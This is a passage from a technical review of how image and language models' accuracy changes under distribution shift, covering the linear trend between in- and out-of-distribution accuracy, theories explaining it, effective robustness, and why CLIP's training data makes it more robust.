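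Part of the scatter for the camera traps is probably measurement noise. Miller and colleagues scored these models by macro F1, which gives every species equal weight, and many species had ten or fewer test images. Removing doubtful labels raised R² by 0.01 or 0.02. The pretrained models also followed a different line from the others. A few shifts, such as the one to tumour slides from a new hospital, produced no clear line.

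The pattern also appears with text. Miller describes a similar experiment with SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia articles. Models scored much lower on new test sets built from other kinds of text, but their new scores were again close to a linear function of their old ones.

### What leaves the line unchanged

Miller and colleagues also varied the details of training to see whether any of them moved models off the line. For CIFAR-10, they varied the networks' depth from 18 to 101 layers, the learning rate, and the strength of regularisation, which discourages overfitting. They tested networks after each of 350 passes through the training data. They also trained models on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 training images.

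These changes often had a large effect on accuracy but moved the models along the existing line. For CIFAR-10.2, R² was 0.99 in each of the three experiments, and results were similar for the satellite images. In one exception, weight decay, a form of regularisation, affected the trend for pretrained camera-trap models.

A half-trained network and a fully trained older type of model with the same ID accuracy therefore tend to have the same OOD accuracy. A team could fit the line using small models trained on part of the data, then use it to predict the OOD accuracy of a model that takes much more compute to train.

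It also means that collecting more data of the same kind usually improves accuracy under the shift, but only by as much as we would expect from the gain in ID accuracy.

### Tests on newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2021 or earlier, and image classifiers have improved a great deal since. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces an image model of the same name, reports results that allow a rough check on nine newer models, each with a simple classifier trained on ImageNet. Their accuracy was between 84.8% and 89.3% on the original test images and between 75.3% and 81.6% on ImageNet-V2.

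The nine newer models lost 7.0 to 9.5 percentage points, compared with 10.3 to 12.5 for eight older models listed by Recht and colleagues. On the probit scale the losses were nearly the same, at 0.30 to 0.35 for the newer models and 0.31 to 0.36 for the older ones. Subtracting the older models' average probit loss of 0.34 predicts the ImageNet-V2 accuracy of all nine newer models to within about one percentage point. That is impressive for a trend at least six years old, especially as the newer models had trained on far larger and more varied collections of images.

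ImageNet may soon stop being useful for testing the trend. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the original test images and found that about 12% of the old labels were wrong. A model that made no mistakes would therefore score at most about 88% on the old labels. Some of the newest models score higher, so they must be reproducing some of the errors. Volkov and colleagues expect ImageNet-V2 to have similar problems at a similar rate.

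Other recent evidence is mixed. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which uses generated images with gradually increasing changes, also reports that ID and OOD accuracy are correlated. Larger models did better under these shifts, but their higher ID accuracy explained the advantage. Within one model family, the larger models did slightly worse than expected from their ID accuracy.

By contrast, *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) compared many variants of the vision transformer, a common type of image network, and reports that the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy under shift was generally not very high. The variants with the best ID accuracy for their size were usually not the best under shift.

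This may partly reflect how similar the variants were. If the ImageNet-V2 models were only a twentieth as spread out along the line, but just as close to it, R² would fall from 0.996 to about 0.38. The result still matters to anyone choosing between several good models, because the line is much less useful for telling apart two models whose accuracy differs by half a point than for telling a 70% model from a 90% one.

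*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared language models' accuracy on original and reworded benchmark questions. Accuracy changed, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. A stable ranking is weaker evidence than a fitted line. Some of the original questions may also have been in the models' training data, so it is hard to say which version counts as in-distribution.

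### What the line can forecast

Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts such as ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, the line predicts OOD accuracy to within one percentage point. They limit the conjecture to models trained in the standard way, by minimising average error on ID data alone.

Some such limit is necessary, because it is easy to build a model that breaks the trend. If a CIFAR-10 model scores 95% on the original images and 88% on the new ones, making it guess at random among the ten classes half the time lowers its scores to about 52% and 49%. An ordinary model that scores about 52% on the original images would score only about 35% on the new ones. The modified model is therefore far above the line, even though it is less accurate than the unmodified model on both test sets.

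More importantly, the forecast applies only to a shift that someone has already measured, because fitting the line requires labelled data from the shifted distribution and results from several models. Miller and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect a line for similar shifts too, but its slope and height could differ. Average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest and hardest of Recht and colleagues' three ImageNet test sets, so a forecast for one set using the line for another could have been wrong by that much.

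A model that does better than expected on one shift does not reliably do so on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested two families of language models on several out-of-distribution datasets at different points during fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). They removed the part of each result that in-domain performance explained, then measured how the remainders correlated between datasets. Whether the correlation between two datasets was positive or negative depended strongly on the model, with no overall pattern.

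*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) may be a real case of accuracy that changes predictably with the shift but shows no trend across models. It studies provenance shift, in which the mix of labels from each data source changes between training and use, and measures accuracy on the group of examples the model handles worst. Across five training runs with different random seeds, ID performance predicted OOD performance poorly, but five models this similar were unlikely to reveal a linear trend. When the shift varied, OOD performance followed a strong linear trend in the logarithm of the parameter that controlled the shift.

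## Why the points fall on a line

The simplest explanation of the line is that the new test set contains more hard images. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* sketches a version in which images are either easy or hard, and the proportions differ between the test sets. Suppose every classifier makes mistakes five times as often on hard images as on easy ones, and the share of hard images rises from 10% to 20%. If a classifier's error rate on easy images is e, its overall error rate is 0.9e + 0.1 × 5e = 1.4e on the old test set and 1.8e on the new one. The ratio of the two error rates is the same for every classifier, so the points fall on a line on plain axes, although probit axes give a better fit.

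Recht and colleagues later gave each image a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², and each classifier a skill k. If a classifier gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(k − τ), its accuracy over the whole test set is

accuracy = Φ((k − m) / √(1 + s²)).

On any test set, the probit of accuracy is a linear function of skill, so a classifier's probit on one test set is a linear function of its probit on another. If the new images are harder on average but vary as much in difficulty as the old ones, every classifier loses the same amount on the probit scale. The CIFAR-10 classifiers each lost about 0.45.

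Recht and colleagues did not regard this as the true explanation, and Miller and colleagues object that it is unclear what "difficulty" corresponds to in real images. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) offer one way to measure it in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*. They trained a group of networks on CIFAR-10 and scored each test image by how widely the networks' averaged predictions spread over the ten classes. The mean score was 0.36 (83% accuracy) on the original test set, 0.55 (71%) and 0.54 (69%) on two rebuilt ones, and 0.64 (57%) on CINIC-10, which takes its images from another source. Most of the drop in accuracy came from a larger share of high-scoring images. The score doesn't explain why very different classifiers tend to misclassify the same images.

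### The Gaussian model

Miller and colleagues start from the data instead. There are two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and each input x is a list of d numbers. In training, the inputs of one class centre on a point μ and those of the other on −μ. Every coordinate has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The shift changes both the centres and the noise:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ.

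Here α scales the distance between the classes, γ scales the noise, and β is the length of an extra displacement in a random direction Δ. Each classifier is linear, so it predicts the class from the sign of the weighted sum θ·x, where θ is its list of weights.

Theorem 1 states that if θ is independent of Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) √(2 log(2/δ) / d).

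On probit axes, the classifiers therefore lie close to a line with slope α/γ, and the largest likely departure from it shrinks as one over the square root of the dimension. The proof has three steps:

1. The classifier is right when y(θ·x) is positive. In training, this quantity is normal with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. ID accuracy is therefore Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), and the probit transform leaves just the ratio of signal to noise.
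2. The same calculation for the shifted data, with αμ + βΔ in place of μ and γσ in place of σ, gives Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ)(θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).
3. The last factor, θ·Δ / ‖θ‖, is the cosine of the angle between the weights and a random direction. In d dimensions it is typically about 1/√d, and the probability that its size exceeds z is at most 2exp(−dz²/2). Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for z gives the bound.

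Miller and colleagues ran a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, μ of length 1, σ of about 0.032, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. With these values, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy should have an OOD accuracy of about 88%. The random term typically moves the OOD accuracy by 0.05 on the probit scale, or about one percentage point. For δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.14 for one classifier and only 0.23 for a thousand at once, because it depends on the number of classifiers only through a logarithm. The linear classifiers in the simulation followed the line closely. So did nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, which are not linear and are not covered by the theorem.

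This shift is very large by the usual measures of distance between distributions. Each class centre moves by about 18 times the standard deviation of the noise, so the total variation distance is practically 1, its maximum. Accuracy is still predictable because most of the movement is in a direction that the classifiers hardly use.

The Gaussian model explains why the points fall on a line better than it predicts the line's position. Its line must pass through the point where both accuracies are 50%, so the ratio of the two probits should be the same for every classifier. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, the ratio was 0.79 for the best network and 0.58 for random features. With the best network's ratio, random features would have an accuracy of 80%, but their actual accuracy was 73%. Some mismatch is to be expected, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and 50% has no special meaning there. The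 difficulty model fits these numbers better because its line can have an intercept.

### From the line to a degradation curve

The theorem also implies that the slope of the line, α/γ, depends on the size of the shift. Suppose the class centres stay where they are (α = 1 and β = 0) and only the noise grows. An ID accuracy of 95% has a probit of 1.645. Doubling the noise halves the probit to 0.82, an accuracy of about 79%. The table shows the results for three classifiers.

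| Noise relative to training (γ) | 80% ID accuracy | 95% ID accuracy | 99.9% ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 71% | 86% | 98% |
| 2 | 66% | 79% | 94% |
| 4 | 58% | 66% | 78% |
| 10 | 53% | 57% | 62% |

Each row of the table would form a perfect line if plotted on probit axes, and each column is a degradation curve. All three curves fall smoothly toward 50%, which is chance for two classes. The best classifier loses only two percentage points at first, then 16 between γ = 2 and γ = 4. The accuracy of a classifier that starts with a large margin can therefore hold steady and then fall under a gradual shift, so this pattern doesn't prove that a new kind of failure has begun.

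The curves are smooth because only the noise changes, and it changes gradually. If α fell suddenly, every curve would drop sharply, but the points would still fall on the same lines.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

The first assumption is that the direction of the shift is independent of the classifier. This holds for any classifier trained only on ID data if the direction is random, but not if the shift targets features that the classifier relies on. In another simulation, Miller and colleagues pointed the displacement against one classifier's weights and made it only 3% as long as before. By the formula in step 2, this lowers that classifier's probit by 0.47, enough to reduce an accuracy of 88% to 75%. Training on data that resemble the shifted distribution also breaks the assumption, but this usually helps the classifier.

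The second assumption is that the shift changes the noise's covariance only by a constant factor. The covariance measures how much each feature varies and how features vary together. The theorem is stated for isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction, but the same argument works for any covariance that changes only in scale.

Without this condition, classifiers with the same ID accuracy can have different OOD accuracies. Suppose one classifier uses only a feature with class means of ±1.645 and a standard deviation of 1, and another uses only a feature with class means of ±0.1645 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both have an ID accuracy of 95%. Adding noise with a variance of 1 to each feature lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 88% and the second's to 57%. If the added noise instead has the same covariance as the features within each class, with a variance of 1 for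 the first feature and 0.01 for the second, both classifiers fall to 88%.

Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding two kinds of noise of similar strength to the test images. R² rose from 0.44 with isotropic noise to 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, so a classifier's typical distance from the line fell from 75% to 26% of the overall spread. This is an impressive result for a theory of linear classifiers, since the experiment used deep networks. But matching the covariance can't fully explain the linear fit, because synthetic fog gave an even higher R² (0.990) and presumably does more to an image than rescale its covariance.

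The relevant covariance may be that of a network's internal features rather than that of the pixels. The last layer of a typical network is a linear classifier applied to features that the earlier layers compute. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) examines these features for CIFAR-10 images with isotropic noise. It compares ordinary networks with networks adapted to the noisy images without labels. One adaptation method recalculates the averages and variances that some layers use to standardise their inputs.

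Before adaptation, the cosine similarity was 0.69 between the clean and noisy class means and 0.75 between the covariances, where 1 means the same direction or shape. After adaptation, the similarities were about 0.99 and 0.97, and R² rose from below 0.4 to 0.99. The slope of the fitted line was 0.758, close to the 0.751 predicted by the average ratio α/γ in the features.

Adapted networks can lie close to a line even when they still lose much of their accuracy, as they did on ImageNet with another kind of noise, where the loss was about 40 percentage points. Kim and colleagues say that they do not have a complete theoretical justification. One gap is that the theorem explains the line only for classifiers that share the same features, and every network has its own. Different networks will share a line only if α/γ is similar in all of them. Across the architectures in this experiment, α/γ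 had a standard deviation of 0.075, and the theorem does not explain why it varied so little.

### Classifiers that make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the observation that different image classifiers tend to get the same images wrong. They do not assume Gaussian data or linear classifiers. For any two classifiers, they define the dominance probability as the chance that the less accurate one is right about an image while the more accurate one is wrong. If classifiers with accuracies of 60% and 80% made mistakes independently, this probability would be 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. Among 66 ImageNet classifiers, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs.

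Suppose three classifiers have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and the dominance probability is zero for each pair. Then all three get the same 60% of images right, the better two get another 10% right, and only the best gets a further 10% right. On shifted data, the accuracy gap between the worst two is the new share of images that only the better two get right, and the gap between the best two is the new share that only the best gets right. The three points stay on a line if and only if the shift changes both shares by the same factor.

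Mania and Sra therefore also need the two distributions to be close, but only in a limited sense. For every three classifiers, they look at the probability of each combination of right and wrong answers, such as the first being wrong and the other two right. They ignore the cases where all three are right or all three are wrong, because changes in these move all the points up or down together. Writing p for a combination's probability on the original data and q for its probability on the shifted data, they require

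(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂.

For ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, this holds with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. If the dominance probability is zero, the middle classifier in the example can be at most 5.5 percentage points from the line through the other two.

Neither condition is enough alone. Without closeness, a shift could change the three groups from 60%, 10% and 10% of images to 50%, 40% and 0%. The accuracies would then be 50%, 90% and 90%, putting the middle classifier 20 points above the line. For classifiers that don't make similar mistakes, Mania and Sra construct a shift within the ImageNet-V2 limits that lowers the middle classifier's accuracy to 57% and raises the weakest classifier's to 65%.

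The guarantee is much looser than the fit it is meant to explain. Over the full range of ImageNet accuracies, from 21% to 83%, it allows departures of about 11 points from the line even when dominance probabilities are zero. The real classifiers were within 4.4 points of a line on plain axes and within one point on probit axes. For the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, closeness requires δ₂ = 1.7, which would allow the middle classifier in the example to be 13.5 points off the line. The observed fit was nearly perfect. The conditions are therefore enough to guarantee an approximate line, but they don't seem to be necessary for a precise one.

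Mania and Sra also doubt that the probit scale has any deep significance. On untransformed axes, a line with one bend fitted the ImageNet results almost as well as a straight line did on probit axes, with an R² of 0.997 compared with 0.998. Many gently curved trends would probably look straight after a probit transform.

Models' mistakes may also be less similar on other data than on these benchmarks. Şimşek and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger networks did worse than smaller ones on minority groups within the data. In such cases, a smaller network is often right where a larger network that is more accurate overall is wrong, so the dominance probability is high.

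### Lines in high-dimensional regression

Other derivations concern regression, in which the model predicts a number and researchers measure its squared error. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, studied two-layer networks that keep fixed, random weights in the first layer and learn only the second. The inputs are Gaussian, and the shift changes their covariance. They let the number of training examples, the input dimension and the number of random features grow in proportion, which allowed them to calculate the error exactly.

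If the network has more random features than training examples and no regularisation, then

OOD error = E₀ + slope × ID error,

where E₀ and the slope stay the same as the number of features changes. The slope is at least 1 for "hard" shifts, which put more weight on directions in which the training data varied little, and at most 1 for "easy" ones. ImageNet results look similar, with a slope above 1 for greyscale images and below 1 for the easiest of Recht and colleagues' three new test sets. With slight regularisation the relation is still nearly linear, but with fewer features than examples it is strongly curved. Tripuraneni and colleagues conclude that linear trends probably have more to do with high dimension than with deep learning as such.

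Their result does not carry over directly to accuracy. In *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022) studied a broad class of regularised linear models and also found an exact linear relation for squared error. For classification error, they could prove only a monotonic relation in general, meaning that a classifier with lower ID error also has lower OOD error. For certain shifts, a line much like the probit one appears. They argue that the line in regression comes from a change in the subspace that contains the features, while the line in classification comes from a change in the features' scale.

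*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) extended the random-feature analysis to disagreement, which is how much two models' predictions differ and which researchers can measure without labels. Without regularisation, disagreement can follow a line with the same slope as the line for error but a different intercept, depending on what randomness the two models share. An error line estimated from disagreement on unlabelled data could therefore have the correct slope but the wrong intercept.

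### What the theories leave open

None of these theories can predict which real shifts will produce a line. Miller and colleagues say so of their own model and of the two based on difficulty. For instance, they could not explain why every synthetic corruption they compared gave a more linear trend on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The closeness that Mania and Sra require can be checked only by labelling the shifted data and testing several classifiers on them, which would already show whether the points fall on a line.

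It is also unclear why a nearest-neighbour classifier and a deep network should share a line on real images, since they have no common set of features to which the Gaussian model could apply. Similar mistakes would explain the shared line, but Mania and Sra do not know whether the similarity comes from the training data, the types of classifier or something else. The only exception they knew of on ImageNet-V2 was CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, which lay above the line. They guessed that CLIP makes different mistakes from the other classifiers, but left testing this to later work.

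## Effective robustness and the role of training data

CLIP lay above the ImageNet-V2 line, meaning that its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 was higher than its ImageNet accuracy would suggest. Researchers call a model's vertical distance above or below such a line its effective robustness. So far, changing the training data has increased effective robustness much more than changing the architecture or the training method.

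### Effective and relative robustness

A new training technique can raise OOD accuracy just by producing a better model all round. To separate this effect from robustness, Taori and colleagues fit a baseline to standard models, which train on ImageNet without any special protection against shifts. The baseline β(x) is the OOD accuracy we would expect from a standard model with ID accuracy x. Then

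effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy).

They also define relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy when someone applies a technique to a particular model:

relative robustness = OOD accuracy with the technique − OOD accuracy without it.

They fit the baseline on the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with ln(p / (1 − p)) and gives almost the same results as the probit transform. For ImageNet-V2, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, report an R² of 0.996 with the logit and 0.995 with the probit. Their fitted baseline is

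logit(β(x)) = 0.9225 × logit(x) − 0.4896.

The following table applies this baseline to four invented models. A is a standard model, and the others are attempts to improve on it.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Baseline prediction | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 57.2% | 57.2% | 0 | – |
| B | 80% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 0 | +11.6 |
| C | 70% | 60.0% | 57.2% | +2.8 | +2.8 |
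| D | 60% | 50.0% | 47.1% | +2.9 | −7.2 |

B is far more accurate than A under the shift but has no effective robustness, because any standard model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet would do as well. D has slightly more effective robustness than C but is less accurate than A on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore look for techniques that improve both accuracy under the shift and effective robustness.

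Someone choosing a model for shifted data should still pick B, which has the highest OOD accuracy. Effective robustness is more useful for research, because it shows whether a technique changes the relation between ID and OOD accuracy or only moves a model along the line.

### Tests on 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 that used some method intended to make them robust, and 30 trained on much more data than the usual 1.2 million ImageNet images.

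Hardly any of the robustness measures helped on ImageNet-V2. Among the more accurate models, the main ones above the line had all trained on much more data, and they gained little. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. More data did not always help. Of two networks trained on JFT, Google's private collection of 300 million images, one was 1.1 points above the line and the other was 0.2 below it.

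Many of the measures worked against the synthetic shifts they were designed for. But among the non-standard models, the correlation between effective robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was only 0.24. A similar comparison for adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image chosen to cause a mistake, gave a correlation of −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as blur and altered brightness, were better predictors than the average over all of them, but training on blurred or brightened images gave models little effective robustness to the new datasets.

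Adversarial training, in which a model trains on such attacks, gave results like those of model D. Taori and colleagues scored models on short video clips by the worst prediction among neighbouring frames. On two video benchmarks, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness. Their relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points, so the original networks were more accurate on the worst frames.

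The results were more encouraging on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Combining two data-augmentation methods, which train on altered copies of images, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Extra training data again gave the highest effective robustness, up to 29.1 points, though not for every model. Methods for improving robustness can therefore help on some natural shifts.

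Measuring effective robustness also requires the right baseline. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than this network scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues had to fit a bent line, because a single straight line would have made ordinary models look unusually robust or fragile.

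### What makes CLIP different

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained to produce similar lists of numbers for an image and its own caption and dissimilar lists for mismatched pairs. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one that best matches the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task.

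Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP loses only 6. A smaller version of CLIP scores 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on ImageNet-V2. Under the baseline of Andreassen and colleagues, an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score 50.4% on ImageNet-V2, so this version has an effective robustness of about 5.5 points.

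The advantage is much larger on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) trained a version of CLIP on the ImageNet training images and about 200 million captioned web images from LAION, a public collection. It scored 68.7% on ImageNet and 50.2% on the drawings. They estimate that a model trained on ImageNet alone, with about the same ImageNet accuracy, would get 14% of the drawings right.

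CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in several ways at once, and Fang and colleagues tried to separate five possible causes of its robustness:

- **Training set size:** Earlier experiments had already shown that training on random subsets of the same data lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness.
- **Language during training:** Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained CLIP on the images with this text and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. Both followed roughly the same line, well below that of the original CLIP. Starting from CLIP's own trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.
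- **Language at test time:** In over a hundred experiments with different captions for the classes, some captions did increase effective robustness. But they did so only by lowering accuracy, much as mixing in random guesses would.
- **The contrastive objective:** Several other methods also learn by pulling matching pairs together and pushing mismatched ones apart. Models trained on ImageNet with these methods had little or no effective robustness.
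- **The training distribution:** CLIP has effective robustness when it trains on YFCC, a collection of 15 million captioned Flickr images. Fang and colleagues trained another network on the YFCC images without their text, then fine-tuned it on labels found by searching the captions for class names. It had similar effective robustness and almost the same accuracy, with 35.7% on ImageNet compared with 37.9% for CLIP.

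"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" (Fang et al., 2022) concludes that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution. Language helps indirectly, because captions let CLIP train on varied images that nobody has labelled.

Some of these comparisons involve weak models. CLIP trained with the Flickr text, for example, reached only 31.5% on ImageNet. But Andreassen and colleagues provide independent support from a much stronger network, trained on labelled JFT images without captions. They matched JFT's classes to ImageNet's and tested the network without further training. It had about as much effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 as CLIP, though its ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower.

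### Near-duplicates and familiar styles

CLIP may do well on drawings because it trained on many similar ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. CLIP was also more accurate on drawings that resembled its training data, with accuracy ranging from 35% on drawings without a close match to as high as 69% on those with a near-duplicate.

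To test whether such matches explain the robustness, they found the ImageNet training image most similar to each drawing, then removed every LAION image that was closer to that drawing. This removed 8.3 million images and left a training set no closer to the drawings than ImageNet is, at least by their similarity score. A new CLIP model trained on the remaining images classified 44.8% of the drawings correctly. Close matches therefore accounted for only about 5 points of CLIP's roughly 36-point lead over the ImageNet models.

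However, this procedure removes close matches to particular test images rather than a whole style. If the test set contains a drawing of a dog, the procedure removes similar drawings of dogs from the training data but can leave drawings of other things. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions such as drawings and paintings. They applied it to the 2023 study's most heavily pruned training set and estimated that at least 6.4% of the images, or more than ten million, were still renditions.

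They then used such classifiers to build a training set of 57 million images, almost all of them photographs. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets. The table shows the average accuracy of CLIP models trained on different sets of 57 million images.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
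| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training set contained no renditions. The ratio between the first and third models' accuracies hardly changed across training sets of 4 to 57 million images, so the effect probably isn't limited to small datasets. On shifted photographs, such as those in ImageNet-V2, the photograph-only model still had as much effective robustness as the LAION models. CLIP therefore seems to benefit both from varied training photographs, which help it classify new photographs, and from training drawings, which help it classify new drawings.

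Training on a variety of styles can also help a model with a style that is missing from its training data. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compares CLIP models trained on mostly natural images with models trained on several styles, leaving out the style used for testing. The models trained on several styles generalised better. So although drawings in the training data explain much of CLIP's success on drawings, a model can also learn something useful about them from other styles, such as paintings.

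### Mixing data sources

Combining more sources does not necessarily make a model more robust. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best for every shift. Shutterstock gave the best results on drawings, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds. On ImageNet-V2, models from all six sources followed nearly the same line.

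When Nguyen and colleagues mixed 7.5 million images from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION, the resulting models fell on a line between those of the two sources. Using all 30 million available images raised accuracy, but the models stayed on the same line. Changing the proportions moved the line gradually from one source's position to the other's. For any given shift, adding the weaker source therefore lowered effective robustness below what the better source provided alone.

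This is consistent with the benefits of variety in the experiments with renditions. Replacing photographs with drawings helped there because the original training set had almost no drawings, whereas YFCC and LAION both already cover many kinds of image. Nguyen and colleagues also found a way to predict the effect of a mixture without training a model on it. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, gave results on the same line as a model trained on both.

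The best source of training data can also depend on which aspect of an image changes. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models on ten factors, such as an object's pose, size or texture. The CLIP models had higher effective robustness on six factors but lower on unusual poses and partly visible objects. CLIP models trained on LAION did better with unusual shapes, while those trained on OpenAI's private dataset did better with unusual poses and backgrounds.

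A property of the trained model might predict robustness more directly than the source of its training data. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) tested several such properties, including how much a model's predictions change as one image gradually takes on the frequency content of another. Some of these measures explained the OOD accuracy of certain CLIP models much better than ID accuracy did, but none was the best predictor for every kind of model and shift.

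### Fine-tuning and pretraining

Fine-tuning usually makes a pretrained model more accurate on a particular task, but it tends to remove effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues took networks pretrained on large datasets, fine-tuned them on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, and tested them after every pass through the data. Effective robustness rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning, and then faded. Networks that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

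By the end of fine-tuning on ImageNet, one network had lost all its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Training on ImageNet may be why the nine newer models in *DINOv3* were all close to the old ImageNet-V2 line despite their huge training sets, since each used a classifier trained on ImageNet. A version of CLIP with such a classifier also had no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

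The networks lost effective robustness during fine-tuning even though their OOD accuracy kept rising, because it rose by less than the baseline predicted from the rise in ID accuracy. Stopping early to preserve effective robustness would therefore have produced a less accurate model on both test sets.

Networks at their peak also made unusual mistakes, which supports Mania and Sra's guess about why CLIP lies off the line. For 4.8% of the ImageNet test images, no standard model gave the right answer. A pretrained network at its peak got about 10% of these images right, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. Both also had higher dominance probabilities than the standard models, so they violated the similarity condition in Mania and Sra's theory. But unusual mistakes don't guarantee effective robustness. After fine-tuning, CLIP still had higher dominance probabilities than the standard models, even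 though its effective robustness was close to zero.

Effective robustness may fade during fine-tuning because the network forgets what it learned in pretraining. Andreassen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a network on CIFAR-10 while continuing to train it on ImageNet, its pretraining dataset. Its ImageNet accuracy was 63%, compared with 39% after ordinary fine-tuning, but it kept no more of its effective robustness. Training on harder examples gave more effective robustness but lower final accuracy.

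Whether pretraining changes the trend also depends on the task. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and networks trained from scratch followed the same line for satellite images but different lines for camera traps. ImageNet contains many animals and few satellite images, so pretraining may have been more relevant to the wildlife task. For camera traps, a line fitted to models trained from scratch is therefore an unreliable way to predict the accuracy of a pretrained model.

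### Baselines for models with different training data

CLIP's effective robustness may partly result from using ImageNet accuracy as the measure of ID accuracy, although CLIP did not train on ImageNet. Suppose one model trains on ImageNet and scores 80% there and 60% on web photographs, while another trains on web photographs and scores 60% on ImageNet and 80% on web photographs. Both score 50% on a third, shifted dataset. If we use ImageNet as the ID test set, the web model seems more robust because it reaches 50% with lower ID accuracy. If we use web photographs, the ImageNet model seems more robust for the same reason.

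*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports this reversal in real models. CLIP models trained on YFCC mostly had higher accuracy on the shifted dataset, ImageNet-V2, than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy, but mostly lower accuracy on it than ImageNet models with the same accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC.

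Their solution is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies, x and y:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b.

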